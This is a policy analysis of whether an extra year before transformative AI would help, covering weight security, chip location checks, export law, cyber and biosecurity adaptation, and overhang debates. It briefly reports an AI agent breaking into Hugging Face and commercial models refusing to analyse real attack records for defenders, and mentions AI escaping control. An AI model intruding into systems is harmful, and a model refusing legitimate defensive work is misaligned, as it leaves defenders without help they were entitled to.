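*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report it summarizes, lists 38 distinct ways to attack, and a thief needs only one to work. SecurityWeek reported in June 2024 that nobody could achieve SL5 for a model that interacts with the internet, and that some of the necessary measures could take five years to put in place. One such measure is hardware that keeps the weights encrypted and decrypts them only while the chip is using them.

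A speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Security* pointed out that AI companies don't publish their security levels. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stronger protections for its most capable model, but designed them mainly to stop criminals and other non-state thieves. *AI 2027* assumed that the leading company would be at about SL2 in early 2026 and working towards SL3. Both levels are well below SL5, and there is little public evidence that any company has come close to SL5 since then.

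The most useful newer document is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out 43 controls and aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff, because companies must plan these years ahead. RAND's five years, counted from 2024, also end in 2029. That leaves perhaps two or three years of work, but only if companies are on schedule. The date is a target, and the standard describes some of its requirements as significant departures from current practice.

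If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2027, even a company that follows this timetable will be a year or two short of SL5. A one-year delay would be long enough only at the early end of the range. But a company could give its most dangerous model the strongest protection, keeping it in an isolated facility with few people allowed access and no internet connection, while selling a weaker model to the public. Securing that facility would be quicker than securing a product with millions of users, although the company would earn less and its researchers would find the strong model harder to use.

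Some people doubt that SL5 is realistic. By one definition, it means that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would have an 80–90% chance of failing over two years, which is hard to achieve for a file that the company uses all day. Attackers are also improving, so a facility that would have met SL5 in 2026 may no longer meet it in 2029. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency and large technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because of advances in AI, the day before the Senate hearing on chip smuggling in December 2026.

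### Checking where a chip is

Tracking chips is easier. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, collect methods that governments or companies could introduce in about a year. One of them measures how quickly a chip answers a message:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
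3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures the delay, which limits how far away the chip can be.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a message within t milliseconds can be at most 100t kilometres away, because the signal has to go both ways. If a server in Singapore gets an answer in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. The chip's owner could make it seem further away by delaying the answer, but could not make it seem closer than this limit allows.

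Network equipment adds delays, so the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That estimate comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This accuracy is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but not to distinguish two data centres in the same city. The method also doesn't show who is using the chip. Avellar and Grunewald note that officials learn little from it while a chip is in transit or in a warehouse.

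Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that reports its chips' identity and location. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 and uses it to monitor more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). That is a small share, since Nvidia sells millions of data-centre chips a year. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States, but it gave no start date.

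Location checks are the simplest kind of hardware-enabled mechanism, a security feature that relies partly on the chip itself. Engineers have proposed others that would do more. A chip could stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a licence, connect to only a set number of other chips, or keep a record that lets an inspector see what kind of work it has done. The chip's owner may have strong reasons to defeat these features and unlimited time to try, so the more ambitious ones probably need protection built into the hardware.

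### Software updates and new chips

Engineers can add a feature to chips already in use if the hardware supports it and the feature needs only new software or firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia's signed reports work only on its Vera Rubin chips and its Blackwell chips, which went on sale around the end of 2024. Older chips can't produce these reports, so officials would have to track them through inspections and paperwork.

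A feature that needs new circuits takes much longer because engineers must design and test it, factories must make the chips, and customers must buy them in large numbers. In March 2025 Nvidia announced the chip generation it intends to sell in 2028, so much of that design may already be settled.

The last step is faster than one might expect. Epoch AI has estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grew about 2.3-fold a year after 2019. If that continues, and every new chip has the feature, then after t years of sales the share of computing power that has it is

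1 − 1/2.3^t,

which reaches half in about 10 months and 81% in two years. Customers don't have to throw their old chips away for this to happen, because the new ones soon outnumber them. A full timeline might look like this:

| Step | Location checks on existing chips | New security hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Development and testing | Up to 1 year | 2 years |
| Manufacture | None | 6 months |
| Reaching half of computing power | Little extra time if the hardware supports it | 10 months |
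| Total | About 1 year | About 3 years and 4 months |

The first column follows Avellar and Grunewald. The two years and six months in the second column are illustrative, but they fit the "several years" that Harack and colleagues expected new security features inside chips to take.

Whether an extra year helps the location checks or the new chip depends on how far away transformative AI is. Suppose that work on both starts today. If transformative AI is six months away, a one-year delay would allow enough time to finish the location checks, which are a software update, but would not help the new chip, which would still be in development. If transformative AI is three years away, the location checks will be ready with or without the delay. The new chip will have been on sale for only six months, and the extra year would raise its share of computing power from 34% to 71%.

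Even 71% may offer limited reassurance, because the unprotected 29% would be about eight times as much computing power as exists today. In this example, the world's computing power grows eightfold before the first protected chip goes on sale, and all of that remains in use. A government that wanted to train a dangerous model in secret would use the old chips. This is a good reason to add even crude checks to current chips instead of waiting for a better design.

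### Smuggling and the law

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (NPR, 2026) reports that he had never acknowledged this before. He argued in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that no company could stop smuggling alone, and said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them.

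Senators still don't know how many chips reached China. Much of their questioning was about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. McGuire explains that its suppliers needed no export licence because it was not Chinese on paper. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but it kept getting chips from Nvidia's other customers. Location checks might have revealed any chips that left Singapore, but they would not have shown who controlled the company or who was renting its chips.

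The government has moved quickly to restrict rentals of computing power. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule that requires licences to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. The rule took effect three days later, but data centres already over the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*.

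Congress has taken longer over the Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether exported chips have been diverted. Members introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). By July it was on track to be included in the Senate's annual defence bill (Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, gave it on the day of Huang's testimony (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). McGuire expects the Act to pass by the end of the year, along with a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell chips to China and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

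If it does, 19 months will have passed since its introduction, and the committee's version gives the Commerce Department another year to impose the requirement. The whole process could take 31 months, although engineers could build the measure in about 12. An early Senate version allowed only 180 days for location checks, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) complains that some of the current deadlines are longer than Rehman's own AI timeline, but adds that they are maximums and the department could move much faster.

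A scandal did more than extra time to move this bill forward. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the committee vote came a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China. Scott's approval came hours before the hearing. The year and a half gave Congress a finished draft with support in both parties by the time the scandal broke.

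Passing the Act would not guarantee location checks on every chip, because the committee's text, which Rehman quotes, also allows other mechanisms, including periodic on-site audits. Whichever mechanism the department chooses, officials will need to investigate suspicious cases. Avellar and Grunewald write that the responsible bureau is short of money and modern technology, and that the $450 million requested for 2027 would not fully close the gap. They suggest using accredited private auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet.

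### Surveillance, tampering and cost

Foreign customers may not want an American company or government to track their hardware. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, replies that the checks protect privacy and give governments no new means of surveillance. This seems mostly right for simple location checks, since a signed number and a delay reveal nothing about what the chip is computing. The objection is much stronger against mechanisms that record a chip's work or can switch it off. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its chips, and other countries could switch to other suppliers if they think the US government can disable their data centres.

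Tampering is the more serious problem. Voltgrid News relays a warning that attackers with enough resources could make a chip appear to be in a permitted country, perhaps by extracting its secret key and having a machine there answer for it. Avellar and Grunewald reply that a check can be worth having even if someone can evade it, because it makes evasion more expensive. They also recommend combining several methods so that a smuggler has to defeat all of them.

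The Super Micro case shows why one method is not enough. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, the smugglers fooled inspectors with dummy servers that had copied labels and serial numbers, and one of the accused posed as a law firm assistant. The dummies could not have signed a message if inspectors had asked for one. Officials could also ask a customer to return a few randomly chosen chips at short notice. If the customer has diverted a tenth of a large stock, a request for 20 chips has about an 88% chance of including at least one missing chip.

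Industry groups have focused on cost and feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him they could do it, though Nvidia put nothing in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Trade associations also want proof that the technology works at global scale before any law requires it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because nobody can prove that without deploying the technology. It also points out that chips already transmit data about their temperature and power use.

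The companies are right that a faulty update could disrupt thousands of data centres. But Nvidia can learn a lot from the 100,000 chips it already monitors, and could extend the checks in stages. The burden on honest customers may be mostly paperwork and delays. A reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that the new export rules were time-consuming, but his company would gladly use Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approved.

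### How security protects a lead

Suppose that the front-runner in AI has a lead of six months and is willing to spend it on safety work before releasing its next model. If a rival steals the weights, the lead might shrink to one month. With a 50% chance of theft, the company can expect a lead of

0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 months.

Better security that cuts the chance of theft to 10% raises this to 5.5 months. The company gains two months for careful testing without any delay to transformative AI. In Greenblatt's Plan C, where the company's lead is the main source of time for safety, those two months could be a large part of the total.

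Security also affects how much a longer delay helps. If thieves have a 30% chance of success each year, they have a 51% chance over two years, so a company that waits without improving its security may lose the lead that allowed it to wait. A secure lead doesn't help if the company uses it to race further ahead. The people who control the model would also have more time to use it for their own takeover.

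Protecting the weights won't preserve the whole lead, because rivals can also steal ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal the techniques behind a model and notes that a brief conversation can convey some of those techniques. But a rival that learns a new training method still has to train its own model, which takes longer with fewer chips. Export controls can therefore protect part of the lead even after a secret has leaked, unless smugglers have already supplied the chips.

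## How far can workplaces, public services and cyber defence adapt in a year?

Restricting access to models and chips only delays the spread of dangerous AI, so the value of the delay depends on what everyone else changes in the meantime. A well-staffed technology company may be able to replace its vulnerable encryption within a year. The US government has given its agencies until 2030 to do the same, and American hospitals took about seven years to adopt electronic records.

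*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing what AI can do or who has it. Suppose criminals use AI to write emails that trick employees into giving away passwords. A company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding its staff's contact details, or less likely to succeed by limiting who can open sensitive files. It can also reduce the damage afterwards, for instance by storing false documents among the real ones so that a thief can't trust what they stole.

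Some adaptation happens without a plan, but usually not enough. Pedestrian deaths in Britain fell partly because people became more careful and partly because of speed limits and road safety campaigns.

### The adaptation window

The adaptation window is the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. It closes because AI gets cheaper to reproduce. Training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing power in 2020. Bernardi and colleagues note that two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost.

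The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer". *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) argues that governments can't permanently stop a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, from spreading. The capability may need a world-class computing cluster at first but only a gaming laptop a couple of years later, so controls would have to become ever more invasive. Toner would rather use the buffer to strengthen defences.

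Companies can give defenders more time to prepare by waiting before they release a model openly. Better forecasts can also add time by letting defenders start before a capability exists. If defenders foresee a capability six months before it exists, and it then takes eight months to spread, they have 14 months to prepare.

An extra year before transformative AI doesn't necessarily give defenders more time to prepare for dangerous capabilities that already exist. If the leading companies pause, their rivals can still catch up with what the leaders have built. But the pause postpones the next dangerous capability, so defenders are less likely to face several at once. Toner doubts that adaptation would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years, and is even less confident that it would work against AI that escapes human control.

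The current windows are short. IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) trail the frontier by about eight months. It expected Chinese organisations to have a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which left about four months to prepare when it published the estimate in August. Even that may have been optimistic. In July the UK AI Security Institute put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025, according to Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

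More than 100 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, similarly warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reported that they also thought defenders could use this time to fix weaknesses that had accumulated for years.

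### When a head start helps defenders

A company can give selected defenders a new model before it releases the weights to everyone. In Commey's model, this gives defenders a real head start only if their protection is working before the public release and before attackers get an equivalent model another way, such as through theft or a foreign release.

Suppose defenders deploy at an average rate of μ per year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ per year, and the public release comes after τ years. The chance that the defenders finish in time is

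μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Here 1/μ is the average time the defenders need, and 1/λ is the average time the attackers need. Three examples show how much a second year adds:

| Defenders need, on average | Attackers need, on average | Chance with a one-year window | Chance with a two-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 13 months | 70% | 72% |
| 2 years | 3 months | 11% | 11% |
| 2 years | 5 years | 36% | 54% |

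The rates in the first two rows come from Commey, who chose them as illustrations because nobody has measured the real ones. In the second row, even an unlimited window would leave the chance at 11%, because the attackers would almost always be ready before the defenders. Slowing the attackers by a year would raise it to 28% with the same one-year window. Cutting the defenders' time from two years to five months would raise it to 38%. A company that only holds its own model back for longer doesn't slow the attackers or speed up the defenders.

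If a hostile government already has an equivalent AI model, withholding another one does not weaken that government and may leave defenders worse off. Withholding can still be right in Commey's model, but only because less capable attackers may have no substitute and nobody can recall weights once they are public.

Restrictions can also hinder defenders during an attack. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 records of the intruder's actions, but the commercial models they tried refused to process real attack commands. They completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own computers. We can't tell from one incident how often this happens, but a hospital or water company would benefit from arranging access to a suitable model in advance.

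Under Commey's main assumptions, giving defenders early access was slightly better than releasing the weights immediately with safeguards. But across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards was best in 44%, early access in 31%, and keeping the model under the company's control in 18%. These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not the chances that each policy is right.

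### Replacing vulnerable encryption

Late in 2026, the people who protect the world's encrypted data were in such a window. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the US government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that officials asked the companies to pause this work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did.

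On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) publicly urged the operators of national security systems to upgrade faster. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, and kept their methods secret.

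The companies didn't name the affected algorithms. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's advice that the widely used 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, since the agency had already been recommending the larger alternatives. Operators can start upgrading without knowing who is right.

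Most defenders lost months of preparation time because the first warnings were private, though an earlier public announcement might also have told attackers where to look. The two companies argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

Fortunately, a replacement already existed. In 2016 the US standards agency, NIST, began a search for "post-quantum" cryptography, methods that a quantum computer should not be able to break. It published the first standards in 2024. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported don't affect these standards, so eight years of preparing for quantum computers also helped against a different threat. Before its December warning, the NSA had also announced measures to protect national security systems against quantum computers.

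The new standards may also need replacing. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that separate research from Anthropic weakened the mathematics behind two of them. There is no practical attack, but Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. In July, its researchers had already used Claude Mythos Preview to find a serious weakness in HAWK, another post-quantum design, though this affected no systems in use (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). Organisations therefore need to be able to change algorithms again without rebuilding the systems that use them.

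The schedules for the change differ by years:

| Who | When the new cryptography is due | Time left from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers of new equipment for US national security systems | From 1 January 2027 | 1 month |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027, with critical systems earlier | Up to 7 months |
| Google | 2029 | 2–3 years |
| US federal agencies | 2030 | 3–4 years |

Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to finish within months work that they had scheduled over several years. They have money, expert staff and fairly new systems. Most organisations are in a worse position and may not know where they use cryptography. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) describes the NSA's six steps, which begin with an inventory for this reason. Hurst points out that military and intelligence agencies may also have to keep equipment running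 for decades.

Some security losses are already irreversible. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now. They can store the messages until someone finds a way to read them, so an upgrade in 2028 won't protect a secret sent in 2026. The NSA also warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later.

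If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2027, Anthropic and OpenAI should have finished their upgrades, but federal agencies could still be up to three years from their deadline. A one-year delay would not give agencies enough time to finish, although they could use it to upgrade their most sensitive systems. An executive order earlier in 2026 moved their deadline forward from 2035. If agencies meet the new date, the order will have saved five years, far more than the delay would. But they may well miss it, and hurried upgrades can cause failures of their own. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations with sensitive data to speed up, but recommended a "measured approach" for most users.

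### Why organisations change more slowly than their tools

AI can write a security patch in minutes, but people still have to test and install it before it protects anyone. Similarly, in ordinary software development, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026; described by MIT Sloan in September) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match the extra code either.

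A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that writing code was originally 36% of the work behind a release, and that AI makes it 2.8 times as fast without changing anything else. The number of releases then rises by a factor of

1/(0.64 + 0.36/2.8) = 1.30.

Even if writing code took no time, releases would rise by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, review it and test it. Better AI will help with some of that work too, but companies also have to decide how far to trust AI reviews and change who approves what. An extra year could help them do this, whereas faster code generation alone would soon stop making much difference.

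The finding may have causes other than organisational limits. Developers may be putting more into each release, or using AI for experiments they never intended to publish. The 180% is also the top of a range, so the gap may often be smaller. The study can't show how fast a company would change its habits under serious threat, or whether a hospital or a tax office would respond the same way.

Hospitals are a well-documented example of how long a large change can take. In February 2009 Congress passed a law that offered them money to adopt electronic health records, with payments starting in 2011. According to US health department figures, the share of general hospitals with at least a basic system rose from 9% in 2008 to 16% in 2010, and then to 84% in 2015. In the fastest year, about one hospital in six adopted such a system.

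The technology was not new in 2008, and the government paid hospitals and doctors tens of billions of dollars. Most of the progress came after the payments began, so an extra year in 2009 would have achieved much less than an extra year in 2012. Some adaptations are faster. A hospital needs only a few days to practise working without its computers, which may be its best protection against an attack in the next few months.

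### Which resilience measures could work soon

In August 2026 IFP made 23 recommendations to prepare for AI that automates its own development. Most concern transparency, government expertise, ways to verify agreements, and export controls. Two aim to improve resilience, one to cyberattacks and the other to biological threats. IFP argues that progress on these two could raise the level of danger at which slowing AI becomes necessary.

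IFP gives a timetable for only two of the measures. It proposes a three-year national effort to find and patch vulnerabilities with AI, and a project to rewrite critical open-source code in a safer programming language before 2030. The other times below are rough estimates based on how much legislation, coordination or construction each measure needs.

| Measure | Useful first results | Most of the benefit |
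|---|---|---|
| Finding and patching vulnerabilities with AI | Months | 3 years |
| Rewriting critical open-source code | 1 year | Before 2030 |
| Sharing data on attacks between companies | 1 year, among a few willing companies | Several years |
| Stockpiling respirators and medicines | 1 year | 2–3 years |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | 1–2 years, if Congress acts | 2–3 years |
| Sequencing samples from travellers and wastewater to detect new pathogens | 1 year at existing sites | Several years |
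| Keeping spare factories ready to make vaccines and drugs | 2–3 years | Many years |
| Cleaning the air in public buildings | 1–2 years for trials | Many years |

Patching is the obvious place to start. AI companies already run smaller patching programmes, and the most widely used software libraries can be patched first. If the three-year effort had started in August 2026, it would have run for 16 months by the end of 2027. A one-year delay to transformative AI would give it 28 of its 36 months. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks vulnerabilities found with AI and passes them to the people who can fix them. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly fixes followed.

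Attackers will also improve during that year. IFP estimates that AI's hacking abilities double about every five months, which would make them roughly five times as great after twelve. Defenders can use the same models, but they will have to keep patching. Rewriting code in a safer language should protect it for longer, because this rules out whole classes of mistakes that patches fix one at a time.

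Calendar time probably matters more in biosecurity. IFP argues that attackers mainly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can increasingly supply, while defenders need factories, equipment and supplies. AI can't do much to shorten the time it takes to build a vaccine factory or fit new ventilation in thousands of schools, so an extra year would let builders finish more of that work if governments had already paid for it. IFP concedes that experts still dispute how much AI helps novices make biological weapons, and that the measured effect was not significant as of mid-2025.

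## When does an extra year add little preparation, or reduce it?

A vaccine factory takes about as long to build whether or not AI is advancing. But a government may not pay for one until it has seen what AI can do, in which case delaying AI also delays the decision to build. How much an extra year adds depends on whether preparation grows mainly with the time that passes (the calendar hypothesis) or with the time people spend living and working with capable AI (the exposure hypothesis).

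### Calendar time and exposure

Suppose that each useful year adds 10 points of preparation, on an arbitrary scale:

Calendar: preparation = 10 × (years until transformative AI)

Exposure: preparation = 10 × (years between the first alarming AI and transformative AI)

Here "alarming" means capable enough to make governments act. If alarming AI is one year away and transformative AI three, the effect of a delay depends on where it falls:

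| Delay | Alarming AI arrives | Transformative AI arrives | Calendar points | Exposure points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 1 | Year 3 | 30 | 20 |
| One year, before the alarming AI | Year 2 | Year 4 | 40 | 20 |
| One year, after the alarming AI | Year 1 | Year 4 | 40 | 30 |
| Alarming AI one year late, transformative AI half a year late | Year 2 | Year 3.5 | 35 | 15 |

Every delay improves society's preparation if the calendar hypothesis is right. If the exposure hypothesis is right, an early delay adds no preparation, and the delay in the last row leaves society less prepared than no delay would.

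Preparation sometimes follows visible advances in AI, but it can also start earlier. European legislators added rules for general-purpose models only after ChatGPT appeared, and the US testing order came about two months after Claude Mythos Preview. But work on post-quantum encryption began long before anyone was alarmed about AI breaking codes. Exposure to more capable AI also doesn't always raise concern, since Americans' concern about AI has stayed flat since 2023 while the technology has advanced quickly.

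Much preparation probably needs both exposure and time, because exposure persuades people to start and the work then takes time. Suppose a safeguard takes two years to build and nobody starts until the alarming AI arrives. In the table, the safeguard is ready just in time with either no delay or the early delay. It is ready a year early with the late delay, and half a year late in the last row.

### Whether faster progress now means slower progress later

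The last row of the table comes from reversing an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In February 2023, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, criticised his view that holding back a useful training method would make people underestimate AI and so lead to more abrupt change later. Christiano replied in the comments that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later.

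As an illustration, he suggested that making AI look a year more advanced today might bring transformative AI only half a year closer. Impressive AI attracts money and talent, which speeds up everything else, but investors still need time to increase their spending, engineers to train, chipmakers to improve their products and companies to build on the new models. Getting one model a year early doesn't move all of those processes forward by a year.

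The speed-up therefore removes a year from the early period, before the more capable AI exists, and adds half a year to the later one. Let an early year be worth 1 and a later year v. The net effect on preparation is

0.5v − 1,

which is zero if v = 2. So if later years are worth twice as much as early ones, the speed-up neither helps nor harms. If they are worth three times as much, society gains the equivalent of half an early year, and if all years are worth the same, it loses that much.

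More generally, if a one-year speed-up of visible AI brings transformative AI closer by s years, the speed-up improves preparation only when

v > 1/(1 − s).

If s is a quarter of a year, later years need to be worth only a third more than early ones. If s is nine months, they must be worth four times as much, and if s is a full year, no value of v is high enough. If slowing visible AI by a year has the opposite effect, it reduces preparation whenever v is above the threshold.

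Christiano had two reasons to think v was large. He expected safety research to become more useful near the end, as Larsen and colleagues did, and investment in safety to grow as the risks became more immediate. He thought most of the safety community's work was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to a catastrophe, though he allowed the average gap might be smaller.

Christiano still didn't recommend speeding AI up in 2023. He thought faster progress had probably changed from good to bad around the time of GPT-3, released in 2020. By 2023 he thought it was probably harmful, though less so than it would seem if people ignored the time regained later. He also said he might later decide that faster progress in 2023 had been beneficial, because the best safety work had yet to begin. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that interviewed him, he believed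 faster AI might leave society less prepared for advanced AI but might also help with other existential risks, and he was highly unsure of the overall effect.

The argument weakens as transformative AI gets closer. For someone who expects it by 2028, the year 2027 is already one of the valuable later years, and little time remains to make up for a lost year. An early slowdown could still be a bad trade for someone who expects it in 2045.

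### Objections to the trade

Replying for Conjecture in *All of Andrea_Miotti's Comments + Replies*, Miotti agreed that progress had changed from good to bad at some point but placed the change around GPT-2, a year earlier, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 made scaling up large language models the dominant approach. Miotti thought the field could have gone another way, for example towards systems that split a problem into parts for small networks to solve, and that many alternatives would have been safer. On that view, a delay in 2019 might have changed which kind of AI people built, a benefit that Christiano's calculation leaves out.

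Miotti also doubted that exposure reliably produces preparation. Greater awareness of AI risk has led some people to push AI forward harder, as habryka also complained. If people respond to alarming AI partly by racing faster, the exposure line in the example should rise by fewer than 10 points a year, and might fall.

A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of technological progress, questioned the claim that time lost now comes back later. The group had compared two simple models. In one, progress follows an underlying trend, so a sudden advance today is weak evidence about where the technology will be in ten years. In the other, advances arrive at random and build on each other, so a large one brings every later milestone closer. The group found no sign in its data on AI and other technologies that a big advance slows the percentage rate of progress afterwards. That would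 put s close to a full year, and almost none of the lost time would come back. But the group had little data, its analysis was unpublished and used no rigorous statistics, and the researcher still guessed that Christiano was right.

Conjecture's main argument was that a small early gain has large effects later because progress is exponential. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, pointed out that this doesn't follow. Suppose AI capability doubles every year and a discovery suddenly raises it by 41%. Every later milestone then arrives six months sooner, whether it was one year away or ten. The gap in capability keeps widening, but the time lost stays at six months. Shah also noted that the "small" gain in Conjecture's graph equaled a third to a half of all the time left before catastrophe.

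Shah is right about the exponential model, although a discovery could take away more time in a model where progress does more to speed up further progress. The disagreement is over s, and neither side had a good estimate of it.

### Computing power that accumulates

An overhang is a gap between what developers could build with the resources they have and what they have built so far. The usual worry is that if a pause stops companies from training stronger models while factories keep making chips, the companies will have far more computing power when it ends. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown 2.3-fold a year. If developers' computing power grew at that rate, they would have about 12 times as much after a three-year pause. They could then skip several sizes of model that they would otherwise have trained and sold one after another.

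If the exposure hypothesis is right, those skipped models are the main loss. Bostrom describes a pause that ends in explosive advances before the world has had a chance to learn from living with weaker systems. In his more extreme case, the pause lasts until someone can run a dangerous AI on consumer hardware, and by then nobody could enforce any rules.

This argument about overhang was common at OpenAI in its early days. In a comment on Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (August 2022), a former employee thought in hindsight that building AI while it was still expensive to scale had slowed later progress. The former employee thought this slowdown was probably worth more than all the extra direct safety work that a slower pace around 2017 would have allowed. But faster progress also had drawbacks that the former employee considered larger still, such as leaving the safety community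 less time to grow.

The argument applies best when chips keep accumulating regardless, and it is less convincing from a company that is adding to the supply. In the discussion of *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, a commenter quoted Mowshowitz's view that Altman's plan to expand chip production invalidated the whole justification for OpenAI's strategy. A government could limit the number of chips, or end the pause in steps so that companies still release the intermediate models.

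Little-known methods can accumulate too. A few people around the text game AI Dungeon knew for some years that models do better when prompted to reason step by step. Once the trick became widely known, companies trained models to do it. Conjecture argued that this delay had slowed progress drastically, so closing an overhang early is just another way of speeding AI up. Shah asked for evidence that the slowdown had been drastic.

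An OpenAI employee gave a useful test in the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. Suppose AGI is exactly ten years away, and pressing a button would complete five years of research at once, followed by five years with no research. Pressing it would clearly be good, because AGI would arrive on the same date but society would have five years to get used to the resulting AI. But if closing an overhang were the only step left before AGI, closing it would clearly be bad.

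The employee thought the first case requires near certainty that someone would close the overhang anyway, and that closing it early would not attract more investment or lead to further discoveries. Real advances rarely meet those conditions. After ChatGPT, for example, companies invested much more in building the next model. The employee concluded that the harm from bringing AI closer usually outweighs the benefit of closing an overhang, which seems right for late 2026.

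### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying the benefits of AI. Most fall into five groups:

| What goes wrong | Examples | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Lost credibility | An early pause looks pointless, so people refuse a later one; nobody heeds the warnings and no catastrophe follows; companies and officials close ranks against safety researchers | A badly timed pause, or just a campaign for one |
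| Poor regulation | Companies tick boxes while the real dangers remain; a temporary halt hardens into a permanent ban | Rules meant to slow AI |
| Displaced development | Work moves underground or to less careful countries; a party to an agreement cheats | An enforced pause |
| Militarisation | An exemption for national security shifts AI work into the military; rival governments compete harder or accuse each other of cheating | An enforced pause, or a campaign that draws attention to AI's strategic value |
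| Stronger state control | Governments build a powerful apparatus to enforce the pause, and politics becomes more totalitarian | An enforced pause |

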